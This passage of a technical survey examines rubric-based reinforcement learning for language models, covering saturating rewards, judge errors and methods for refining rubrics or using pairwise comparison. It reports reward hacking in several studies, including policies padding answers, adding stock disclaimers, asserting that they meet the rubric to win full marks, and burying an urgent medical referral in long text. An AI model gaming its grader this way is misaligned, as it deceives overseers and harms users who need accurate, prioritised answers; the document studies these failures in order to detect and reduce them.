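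The fraction *c* also depends on the policy. If training restarts from a policy whose responses nearly all lie on the flat part, *c* is close to 1 and the win rate is close to 50%, which means no progress. The equivalent in GRPO is that nearly every group is tied.

### Rewards that flatten on purpose

Some researchers flatten the top of the reward deliberately. A Bradley–Terry reward model has no maximum score, so a policy can keep raising its reward by exploiting errors in the model. In 2024, Zihao Wang and colleagues proposed a log-sigmoid transformation in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*:

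$$u=\ln\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$$

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry formula, not a standard deviation, and *r*<sub>ref</sub> is a reference score for the prompt. The transformed reward can't rise above zero. Raising a response's score from five points below the reference to four points below adds 0.99 to the transformed reward, while raising it from four points above to five points above adds only 0.01. Training therefore concentrates on fixing poor responses.

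Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, also argue for bounded rewards, but use the S-shaped function without the logarithm. The reward is then the probability that the response beats a reference response under the Bradley–Terry model. The function flattens at both ends, so it also gives little reward for improving a terrible response.

GRPO can undo part of this protection. Suppose four responses score −2, 1, 1 and 6 relative to the reference, and the 6 comes from an error in the reward model. The log-sigmoid lowers the advantage of the response that scored 6 from 1.57 to 0.82, and the advantage of the one that scored −2 from −1.22 to −1.71. But if the scores are 4, 4, 4 and 5, the advantages are the same with and without the log-sigmoid, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which reverses the compression. When all the scores in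 a group are high, a bounded reward limits hacking only if the algorithm doesn't rescale each group.

Whether to flatten the top depends on how well the reward ranks the best responses. If it ranks them better than chance, flattening discards useful information. If it tends to score the worse ones higher, a flat top is safer, because its limit is 1 − *c*/2 rather than 1 − *c*. If the order is random, the limit without flattening is also 1 − *c*/2 on average, but the policy moves further from its starting point for no gain.

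Low reward variance may be the bigger problem in a short training run, as in the early results of Razin and colleagues. Bounding the reward is more valuable in a longer run because the policy has more time to exploit grading errors at the top of the scale. If only the final answer to a mathematics problem matters, a maximum reward of 1 leaves out no relevant difference between correct answers, and discarding groups of all-correct answers loses little.

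For open-ended work, a developer can collect pairs of the policy's highest-scoring responses, ask experts which response in each pair is better, and check how often that response also got the higher reward. The developer needs to repeat this check during training because the policy moves towards high-scoring responses that may be unlike any in the original sample.

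## When rubric scores rise and quality falls

Training a model on rubrics usually raises its rubric scores, but its answers may get worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. One model judged the answers during training. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded them again, crediting a criterion only if all three agreed the answer met it.

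This design separates faults in the judge from faults in the rubric. If the training judge credits criteria that the panel rejects, the judge is at fault. If the panel prefers the trained model when grading with the rubric but the original model when grading without it, the rubric is probably at fault.

### Credit the answer didn't earn

The researchers compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the criteria, and the strong judge on 92%. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the share, by weight, of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

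Part of the rise may come from the judge's random errors, which make up more of the new credits as real improvement slows. But the medical model trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench, which a different model graded. Its score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They treated a partly met requirement as fully met, inferred a claim that wasn't in the answer, or accepted something on the right topic that didn't meet the criterion.

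*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) studied an extreme case, in which the judge gives credit for content that is absent. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether this depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

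To see how common this is, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the generic statements instead, they gave credit in 93% and 95% of cases, respectively. The required content therefore made less difference than one would expect, although some deletions may have been incomplete.

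Such a mistake can reverse a training update. Suppose three replies to the warfarin question score 0.90. A fourth meets every criterion except the first, because it says only that head injuries can be serious and doesn't tell the man to go to hospital. It should score 0.80, which gives it an advantage of −1.73 under GRPO. If the judge wrongly credits it with that advice, it scores 1.00 and its advantage becomes +1.73, so training makes replies like it more likely.

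As a remedy, Fan and Yoon have the judge score, for each criterion, whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports the answer. The lowest of the three scores determines the credit. Their method also rewrites vague criteria during training and gives more weight to those the policy often fails. On PubMedQA, a test with an answer key, it beat ordinary GRPO by 6 to 20 percentage points with three different models. But it beat the best of the other training algorithms by only 0.2 to 1.8 points, and each result comes from a single training run.

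### What the rubric leaves out

A stronger judge doesn't solve the whole problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when it used the rubric, but the same three models preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. A majority of the panel picked a winner both times on 432 prompts. The trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of these, while the reverse happened on only 8.

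The researchers say this happens because rubrics mostly reward adding things. They sorted 12,956 criteria into two classes. Presence criteria reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a warning to see a doctor. For absence criteria, the judge checks that the answer contains nothing false or unwanted.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met by original model | Met by trained model |
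|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Absence | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The remaining 1.1% of the weight fits neither class. The gain on presence criteria added 13.4 points to the total score, while the loss on absence criteria subtracted 0.2. Even if the trained model had failed every absence criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points compared with the original. Safety disclaimers, a kind of presence criterion that a stock sentence can often satisfy, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

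The answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. For a given prompt, versions that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of false claims. This suggests that they had more errors because they contained more claims.

Without the rubric, the panel rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Completeness rose by 1.1 points, but conciseness fell by 2.9, relevance by 1.1 and factual correctness by 0.9. The overall rating fell by 1.0. The two verdicts are compatible because the answers earned rubric points for the added material, while the judges without the rubric also marked them down for padding and errors.

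The disagreement was milder on HealthBench, whose rubrics give absence criteria 22.5% of the weight, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. That fits the explanation, but the prompts were also different, and the team did not test whether changing the balance of criteria would affect the result.

### How high scores hide the problem

This happened well below the top of the scale. The trained model met only 42.7% of the rubric by weight, while the original model scored 75% when the researchers put the rubric in its prompt. The rubric scores clearly separated the two models, but in the opposite order to the judges without the rubric. Grading errors therefore matter for weaker responses too, not only for the best ones discussed in the previous section.

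Saturation makes such a fault harder to notice. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Late in training, the average reward was 98%. GPT-4o-mini's score for the model on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, kept rising, to 72%. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, graded the same answers, the score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. A developer who saw only the 98% reward would probably conclude that training had succeeded.

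Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias, which makes a judge's scores always too high or always too low, couldn't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rose. A bias about style could, because the policy's style changes during training. Leaving out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step reduced the decline but didn't stop it.

A judge can even give full marks for a mere assertion that the answer is good. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to imitate answers from a teacher model that could see the rubric, then trained it further with rubric rewards. Asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, the model wrote that it had presented the derivation and that "the response meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave this answer 1.000, but gave only 0.648 to another model's answer that actually wrote out an expression for the required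 sum.

A keyword search flagged 75% of the first model's answers for this kind of self-praise. The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for mere claims of correctness. The first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the score of the second model, which had learned from a teacher's corrections to its own text, fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. The stricter instructions thus widened the gap between the models from about six points to nearly fifty. The search had flagged only 1.7% of the second model's answers, so few were regraded, and its small drop doesn't prove that the stricter instructions were fair to good answers.

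### Making up for a missed emergency

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the mismatch between scores and quality to the way rubrics add up points. In a weighted sum, an answer can miss the most important decision and earn the points back with minor additions.

The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and graded it on HealthBench. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the detailed criteria for each conversation, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was to state the emergency referral clearly and not bury it in text.

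The researchers could see the incentive before training, when they edited the untrained model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than the effect of a harmless paraphrase. The weighted sum may not be the only reason this drop was so small. The judge could also have kept giving credit for the missing advice, as in Fan and Yoon's experiment.

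The proposed remedy, ProRubric, groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. If the warfarin rubric grouped the hospital advice, the bleeding warning, the danger signs and the late symptoms, together worth 11 of the 20 points, an answer that omitted only the hospital advice would lose all 11 and score 0.45 instead of 0.80. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care.

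| Training reward | Score on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, adjusted weights | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 |

Shortening the answers by 42% hardly helped, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Changing how the same criteria were combined recovered about a third of the loss, but even ProRubric left the model 17 points below where it started. Missing criteria may account for some of the rest, as Mahmoud and colleagues would predict. Adding one heavily weighted criterion about answering the question and staying in scope raised the weighted-sum result to 34.2, but this is weak evidence because the new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test.

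Grouping also reduces resolution. When the researchers merged all the criteria into one group, about two-thirds of the rollout groups had identical rewards. A stricter rule prevents minor points from making up for a serious omission, but it gives the same score to answers that differ in many smaller ways.

### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the usual coverage score and adds a measure of how much of the answer is worth including. Its reward, FORK, works in five steps.

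1. A model splits the answer into units of about one sentence.
2. The judge matches each satisfied criterion to the units that helped satisfy it. Those units share one credit equally, so three sentences that repeat the same advice get a third each.
3. A unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets for that answer.
4. The judge separately checks whether each unit is factually correct.
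5. Precision *P* is the share of units that are both necessary and correct.

The reward combines precision with coverage *R*, the ordinary rubric score:

$$r=\frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R}$$

A β above 1 gives coverage more weight. With β = 1, an answer with 90% coverage and 30% precision gets a reward of 0.45, while one with 80% on both gets 0.80. The ordinary rubric would score the first answer higher.

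The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical prompts, and GPT-5.4 compared its answers with the original model's without using a rubric.

| Training reward | Coverage | Precision | Wins against original | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
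| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

FORK kept most of the gain in coverage with answers less than half as long. With β = 1.25, coverage was as high as with the ordinary reward, and the model also met more absence criteria than the original (42.9% against 40.4%). The two general criteria for necessary and correct content hardly helped, perhaps because they were only two items in a long weighted list.

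The results in science were more mixed. FORK raised the win rate from 38.6% to 61.5% on prompts like those used in training, and from 16.1% to 67.1% on ResearchQA, a separate set of research questions. But coverage on ResearchQA was 5.5 points lower than with the ordinary reward, which is a loss for users who want a thorough survey of a topic.

### How far to trust a judge without a rubric

Much of the evidence that rubric training makes answers worse comes from judges working without the rubric, and these judges have biases too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for flattery and for answers that vouch for themselves, in addition to the well-known preference for long answers. The trained models write longer answers, so a preference for length can't explain why the judges preferred the original model.

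The judges' instructions might have affected the comparison. Mahmoud and colleagues told them to rate conciseness and to base the factual correctness rating on the number of errors, so a long answer gets a lower rating than a short one with the same proportion of false claims. The instructions also said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a reasonable view of quality, but it means that the comparison had its own criteria.

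Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions for their main results, then repeated some comparisons with different instructions. FORK with β = 1 won both times, with 68.0% and then 84.8%. But a variant of FORK whose answers were nearly twice as long went from 20.7% to 88.6%. The researchers didn't report results under the second instructions for the model trained on coverage alone, so that model might have lost less badly under them, or even won.

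The choice of judge also matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models compare answers from before and after ordinary rubric training. The table shows how often each judge preferred the original model's answers, leaving out ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
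| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges preferred the original model in medicine and the trained model in writing, but they gave opposite verdicts in science. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's own science results also differed by method. It scored the trained model lower when it graded each answer on four general criteria, including avoiding repetition, but preferred that model's answers when it compared whole answers, apparently because their extra completeness outweighed their length.

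The physicians' criteria are a more reliable standard in medicine because people wrote them, although a model still applied them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 for agreement with physicians' verdicts, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. On criteria about complex responses, it scored 0.45 and the physicians scored 0.57. This larger gap could matter when the answers are very long.

Tests with an answer key don't use the judge, and their scores show no comparable collapse. After ordinary rubric training, the 4B model's score fell from 65.2% to 62.6% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and rose from 41.1% to 44.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The model seems to have kept most of its knowledge while getting worse at deciding what to tell a patient first. Multiple-choice questions can't measure that skill, but physicians could measure it by comparing the two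 models' answers without knowing which model wrote them.

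## Adding criteria that separate answers the old rubric tied

When two answers tie because the rubric omits something, comparing them can reveal a criterion to add. For example, a developer who reads answers C and D to the warfarin question side by side could add a criterion for D's advice about driving. Doing this by hand for thousands of prompts is impractical, so several research groups have language models do it.

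### From a tied pair to a new criterion

Zhang and colleagues had proved that ranking errors among the best answers do the most harm in training, so they looked for criteria that separate strong answers from each other. Their method, refinement through differentiation, starts with a pool of candidate answers to one prompt and a rubric that GPT-4.1 wrote from the prompt alone.

1. A model scores every candidate with the current rubric.
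2. A program picks the two candidates with the highest scores.
3. GPT-4.1 reads both answers and the rubric, and identifies what distinguishes the answers.
4. It writes those differences into the rubric by adding, rewriting, splitting or deleting criteria.
5. The next round repeats these steps with the new rubric, which may put a different pair on top.

GPT-4.1's instructions include the rule of thumb that a model should fail about half the criteria, which is also the rate at which verdicts are most informative.

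The candidates come from stronger models, because the policy rarely writes excellent answers. Training an ordinary reward model on such answers worked badly. In medicine, a policy trained with that reward model won 22.4% of its comparisons, against 26.8% when the reward model had learned from the starting policy's own answers. The researchers suspect that a reward model picks up superficial features of the stronger models' writing, which a rubric leaves out.

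One of their examples asks for the likely diagnosis of a girl with recurrent pain at the inner corner of the eye, chills, double vision and a congested optic disc. Both answers correctly name cavernous sinus thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes. Under the original rubric, both score 18/20, missing only a criterion about telling the user to seek care. The refined rubric gives two points for saying that urgent imaging must confirm the diagnosis, and one for noting that other nerves may be affected. Only the first answer earns these points, so it scores 25/27 and the second 22/27.

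A doctor would probably agree that the imaging matters. But as printed, only the second answer explains how an infection near the tear duct can spread to the veins behind the eyes, and a three-point criterion for that explanation would have restored the tie. So the winner depends on which differences GPT-4.1 turns into criteria.

### How much the refined rubrics helped

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the different rubrics. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The researchers also checked how often each rubric ranked two answers in the same order as GPT-4.1, using pairs of strong answers from Qwen3-8B and pairs of weak ones from the base model.

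| Rubric | Wins, general | Wins, health | Wins, finance | Agreement, strong pairs | Agreement, weak pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined on one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined on one strong pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined on four strong pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four strong pairs, 16 source models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

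Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the good pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro the strong ones, except in the last row. Refining the rubric with four strong pairs raised agreement by 8.9 points on strong answers and by only 2.7 on weak ones, as intended. In longer training runs, policies trained on the initial rubric or on a rubric refined with one pair peaked early and then got worse. Policies trained on a rubric refined with four pairs from varied models declined much later.

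An agreement of 49.2% is better than chance because the study counted every tie as an error. A rubric that tied 30% of the pairs and ordered the rest at random would agree with GPT-4.1 only 35% of the time.

The same rule makes the improvement hard to interpret. Suppose refinement cut the tie rate on strong pairs from 30% to 10%. The initial rubric would then have correctly ordered 58% of the pairs it separated (40.3 out of 70), and the refined one 55% (49.2 out of 90). Agreement would have risen even though the rubric had become slightly less accurate on the pairs it separated.

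GPT-4.1 also proposed the criteria and judged the results. The researchers used one model for both so that disagreements between two models couldn't affect the comparison, but as a result the win rates mainly measure how well a rubric captures GPT-4.1's preferences. HealthBench is a more independent check because physicians wrote its rubrics. The HealthBench score rose from 30.0% with the initial rubric to 35.1% with four pairs from varied models.

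In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested the method with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writing the rubrics. They used nine sets of response pairs in which one response was labelled as better, and counted ties as half correct, so random guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was 71.1% with rubrics written in one go and 76.0% with refined ones. Much of the gain came from reasoning problems, where accuracy rose from 62.1% to 84.2%. On the two sets of chat responses, accuracy hardly changed (63.0% to 63.1%, and 73.3% to 72.0%). Refined rubrics can therefore detect real differences in quality, but the evidence is much weaker for open-ended conversation, where rubrics are most needed.

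### Writing new criteria during training

A rubric finished before training can miss habits that the policy develops later, such as praising its own answers. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends the rubric at every training step. Its method, OnlineRubrics, takes eight pairs of answers to each prompt. One answer in each pair comes from the current policy, and the other comes from either the starting model or the previous step's policy.

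The model o3-mini lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight of these to a human-written rubric. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B when the previous policy generates the second answer. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are sets of prompts on which a model judge compares the policy's answers with another model's.

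| Training rubric | Score on human-written rubrics | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 61.0 | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| Plus criteria from pairs | 63.2 | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Criteria drawn from pairs of answers gave clearly more wins than criteria drawn from single answers, but almost the same score on the human-written rubrics. Adjusting for length shrinks the AlpacaEval gain over the human-written rubric from 8.6 points to 2.4, so much of that gain may come from longer answers.

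A new criterion can separate tied answers by rewarding a mistake. In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards saying that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that only carbon dioxide causes this reaction, which is wrong because sulphur dioxide does too. The researchers describe this addition as a desirable quality that the rubric overlooks, but a criterion for it would give the higher score to the answer with the error.

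### Splitting a criterion that every answer meets

Sometimes the rubric covers the right subject but is too coarse, as when a short and a long list of danger signs each earn two points on the warfarin rubric. *RuACT* handles such cases by splitting a criterion that every response in a rollout group satisfies. A model proposes several narrower "child" criteria, and a judge applies them to the current responses. The method keeps up to three children that some responses pass and others fail.

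The children share the weight *w* of the original criterion, so splitting it doesn't make the subject more important. If *e* is the verdict on the original criterion and *e<sub>k</sub>* the verdict on child *k* of *m*, the response earns

$$w\left[\frac{1}{2}e+\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}e_k\right]$$

Suppose the danger-sign criterion has child criteria for repeated vomiting, increasing drowsiness and seizures. A list with only one of these signs now earns 1.33 points, and a list with all three earns 2.

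The filter checks only that a child separates the responses. The researchers tested whether it separates them by quality by grading 2,400 new responses and comparing the resulting order with an independent model judge's verdicts. As a control, they shuffled the children so that the children no longer matched the criteria they were meant to refine. Ties count as half in the agreement column. The last column is estimated from the other two.

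| Criteria | Pairs with different scores | Agreement with quality judge | Estimated agreement on separated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.9% | 57.7% | 62% |
| With matching children | 88.9% | 60.8% | 62% |
| With shuffled children | 90.4% | 53.6% | 54% |

The matching child criteria separated many more pairs at about the same accuracy as before. The shuffled child criteria separated slightly more than that, but the order they gave was close to random. This is the clearest evidence that a falling tie rate is a poor measure of whether a rubric has improved.

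Finer criteria can saturate too. The method kept only 21% of the 93,523 child criteria it tested, mostly because the others gave all eight responses the same verdict. During training, the share of proposed child criteria that every response already satisfied rose from 43% to 54%.

Splitting alone raised Qwen3-4B's average on four medical and scientific benchmarks from 56.5% to 57.3%. The full method reached 59.1%, but it also trains the policy to meet criteria that every response fails, so only part of that gain comes from restoring score differences among the top responses.

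### When the answers are alike

A new criterion is useful only if the tied answers differ in a way that matters, because it can separate nearly identical answers only on something trivial. RACE, the training method in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, tries to avoid trivial distinctions by checking how similar the answers are before attributing the tie to the rubric.

The researchers first studied a baseline in which one model alternates between answering prompts and learning to write rubrics, on a fixed schedule. They measured exact ties on the same 100 prompts each time. At step 200, 32% of the rollout groups were tied. The share fell to 27% at steps 400 and 600, then rose to 29% at step 800 and 44% at step 1,000, so regular training in rubric writing didn't prevent ties from returning. Faulty rubrics may account for some of the late increase, since the share of rubrics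 with invalid formatting also rose from 5% to 18% over the last 200 steps.

RACE treats each group according to its scores and its texts.

| Scores in the group | Answers in the group | What RACE does |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly different | Any | Trains the policy on the group |
| Tied or nearly tied | Alike | Skips the group |
| Tied or nearly tied | Varied | Skips the group, but saves two answers for training the rubric writer |

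RACE counts answers as alike only if they share many short word sequences and are close in meaning, as measured by a language model's numerical representation of the text. This is a rough test of whether the rubric has missed something, because two replies may give equally good advice in different words, and it would still treat their tie as a failure of the rubric.

The rubric writer is then trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each saved group. It earns a higher reward for a rubric that puts them further apart in the same order. That order comes from the old rubric, which RACE has just flagged as inadequate for the prompt. If all the scores are equal, a mechanical rule determines which answer counts as better. Near-ties made up only about 5% of the cases the researchers examined, but a small lead under a poor rubric is also weak evidence of quality.

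During RACE's training, 24.5% of the groups tied exactly, with no upward trend (24.2% around step 50 and 22.4% around step 700). The baseline's rate was 44%, but RACE's figures come from thousands of training groups at different steps from the baseline's, so the difference may partly reflect the choice of prompts. Most ties still occurred near the top of the scale, with every answer scoring at least 0.8 in 95.5% of the tied groups. The average spread of scores within groups also shrank from 0.073 to 0.064.

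On eight benchmarks, the policy trained with RACE averaged 73.0, compared with 71.3 for a published method with a fixed schedule. When the researchers drew the rubric writer's training data from all prompts instead of the saved failures, the average fell to 71.4, so targeting the failures seems to help. A conventional reward model picked the best response on a standard test 86.4% of the time, compared with 49.2% for RACE's rubrics, but the policy trained with it averaged only 63.5. As in the experiments of Razin and colleagues, accuracy alone was a poor predictor of how well a reward trains a policy.

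### Weighting criteria by what they reveal

Some tied answers can be separated without a new criterion because they met different criteria. Answers A and B both scored 0.90 on the warfarin rubric, but A missed the painkiller and the list of medicines, while B missed the warning about late symptoms. That difference is lost when the points are added up. Yazdani and colleagues recover it with Rubric Response Theory, which uses the item response curves described earlier to turn a response's verdicts into a reward.

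A small network reads the prompt and each criterion, and predicts the criterion's difficulty and discrimination. New verdicts update these predictions during training. The reward is the quality θ that best explains the whole pattern of passes and failures:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_{\theta}\left[\sum_j \ln P(v_j\mid\theta)-\frac{\theta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

Here *v<sub>j</sub>* is the verdict on criterion *j*, and *P* is its probability for a response of quality θ. The last term pulls the estimate towards zero, with a strength set by the constant σ, so that a response with full marks gets a finite reward.

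With the logistic curve, the order of the responses depends only on the total discrimination of the criteria each one passes. Suppose the late-symptom criterion has a discrimination of 1.5 and the other two have 0.5 each. A then loses 1.0 and B loses 1.5, so A gets the higher reward. Yazdani and colleagues use a similar curve based on the normal distribution, so difficulty also affects the order.

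This reward ignores the points the rubric's author assigned. A criterion's discrimination measures how closely it tracks the overall quality of the responses, not how much it matters to the user. If the criterion for advising the user to go to hospital tracked overall quality poorly, an answer that left out that advice might lose little reward.

The method left 2% to 58% fewer tied pairs than adding up points did, depending on the dataset and model. But responses with identical verdicts, such as C and D, still get identical rewards.

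When trained with this method, Qwen3.5-4B satisfied 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than with ordinary rubric rewards. Two other models performed about the same with either method (0.2 points lower and 0.1 higher with the new one), and each result comes from a single training run. The method performed better than ordinary scores when the researchers added grading errors to certain criteria, but slightly worse when the errors affected all criteria equally or favoured long answers. It also assumes that every criterion reflects one shared quality, which is doubtful for a rubric that rewards both completeness and brevity.

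### Testing whether a new criterion matters

A sensible-looking criterion can make a rubric worse. Yang and colleagues give the example of a question whose correct answer is Canberra. The rubric has one criterion for correctness and two for style, all with equal weight, so a wrong answer in the right style beats a correct answer in the wrong style by two points to one.

Reading a rubric doesn't reliably reveal such faults. The team had a model add a plausible but harmful criterion to the rubrics of existing benchmarks, then asked two other models which version was better. On HealthBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the original rubric 40% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only 15%, perhaps because the longer version looked more thorough. When the models compared answers written to satisfy each version, DeepSeek identified the better rubric 91% of the time and Gemini 76%.

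The team's method therefore tests each proposed criterion on answers before adding it.

1. A model writes an answer that meets the criterion, then makes a second version with the smallest edit that breaks it.
2. The model writes another strong answer from scratch that doesn't meet the criterion, then edits it so that it does.
3. A judge compares the two versions of each answer. The criterion enters the rubric only if the judge prefers the version that meets it both times.

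The second answer is necessary because removing material often damages an answer that depended on it. Suppose a question asks which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and a proposed criterion requires checking the options in at least two separate steps. Deleting the steps from an answer leaves a bare "29", which looks worse. But adding a second step to an answer that says 29 is the only option not divisible by 3 doesn't improve it, so the method rejects the criterion.

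With rubrics built this way, a model judge picked the better response 79.2% of the time on the nine sets described above, compared with 76.0% for the method of Zhang and colleagues. Without the second answer, accuracy fell to 76.1%. The judge still makes the final decision, though, and if it lacks the relevant facts about sulphur dioxide, it may well choose the false statement about limewater both times.

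### Comparing scores after the rubric has changed

Changing the rubric also changes what a score means. Both answers about the girl's eye started at 90%. After the refinement, the first scored 93% and the second 81%, though neither answer had changed. A developer who revises the rubric and then sees a model's average score fall can't tell from the scores alone whether the model got worse or the rubric got stricter.

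This doesn't prevent training, because GRPO compares only responses in the same group, which are all scored with the same rubric. To track progress over time, Rezaei and colleagues used a separate set of prompts with fixed, human-written rubrics. But fixed rubrics still have the gaps and the ceiling that new criteria are meant to remove.

A developer can also store old answers and regrade them with each new rubric. This applies the same criteria to old and new models, but the developer has to repeat the grading after every revision. The comparison may still favour the new model if the latest criteria came from its answers.

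Rubric Response Theory doesn't remove the problem. It pulls its quality estimates towards the same zero point throughout training while it keeps updating the difficulty of the criteria. When the policy improves and passes more criteria, the method can therefore lower its estimates of their difficulty instead of raising its estimates of answer quality. Yazdani and colleagues used ordinary rubric scores to measure progress.

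*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a fixed scale with new criteria for every pair of answers. A model first lists how the two answers differ, then derives weighted criteria from the list and compares the answers on each one, from −2 for much worse to 2 for much better. Listing the differences first raised accuracy on a benchmark of labelled responses from 88.9% to 90.7%. Because the criteria change with each pair, the scores measure how far one answer is ahead of the other but can't be used to compare either with last month's answers.

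## Comparing two outputs instead of scoring each

A developer can switch to pairwise comparison instead of improving the rubric. The method comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to measure things that have no natural unit.

### Thurstone's comparative judgement

In 1927 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to measure qualities such as the seriousness of crimes or the excellence of handwriting. He assumed that an object makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it, and that these impressions follow a normal distribution around an average. People may struggle to put a number on an impression, but they can usually tell which of two is stronger. If objects *i* and *j* have average impressions μ<sub>*i*</sub> and μ<sub>*j*</sub>, then

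$$P(i \succ j)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2-2\rho\,\sigma_i\sigma_j}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ<sub>*i*</sub> and σ<sub>*j*</sub> measure how much the impressions vary, and ρ is the correlation between the impressions. If the denominator is the same for every pair, this formula gives nearly the same curve as the Bradley–Terry formula.

Judging two answers together helps partly because the judge's errors on them are correlated. Suppose one answer is better by half a standard deviation of the judge's error. If the errors on the two answers are unrelated, the judge prefers the better one 64% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, for example because the judge misreads the question in the same way for both, most of the error cancels out and the judge prefers the better answer 76% of the time.

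Seeing both answers also draws a judge's attention to their differences. *SCAN* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a judge compares two responses by identifying the differences, deciding which response does better on each, and picking a winner based on the most important ones. A judge that reads one answer at a time has to guess which features will matter.

Another advantage of comparison is that Bradley–Terry scores have no maximum. If a new answer beats the previous best three times in four, its score is 1.1 higher (the natural logarithm of 3). An answer that beats the new one three times in four scores another 1.1 higher, and this can continue indefinitely. But the opponents have to improve too. Against the original best answer, three successive winners would win 75%, 90% and 96% of the time, so comparisons with a fixed opponent eventually saturate, just as scores on an easy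 criterion do.

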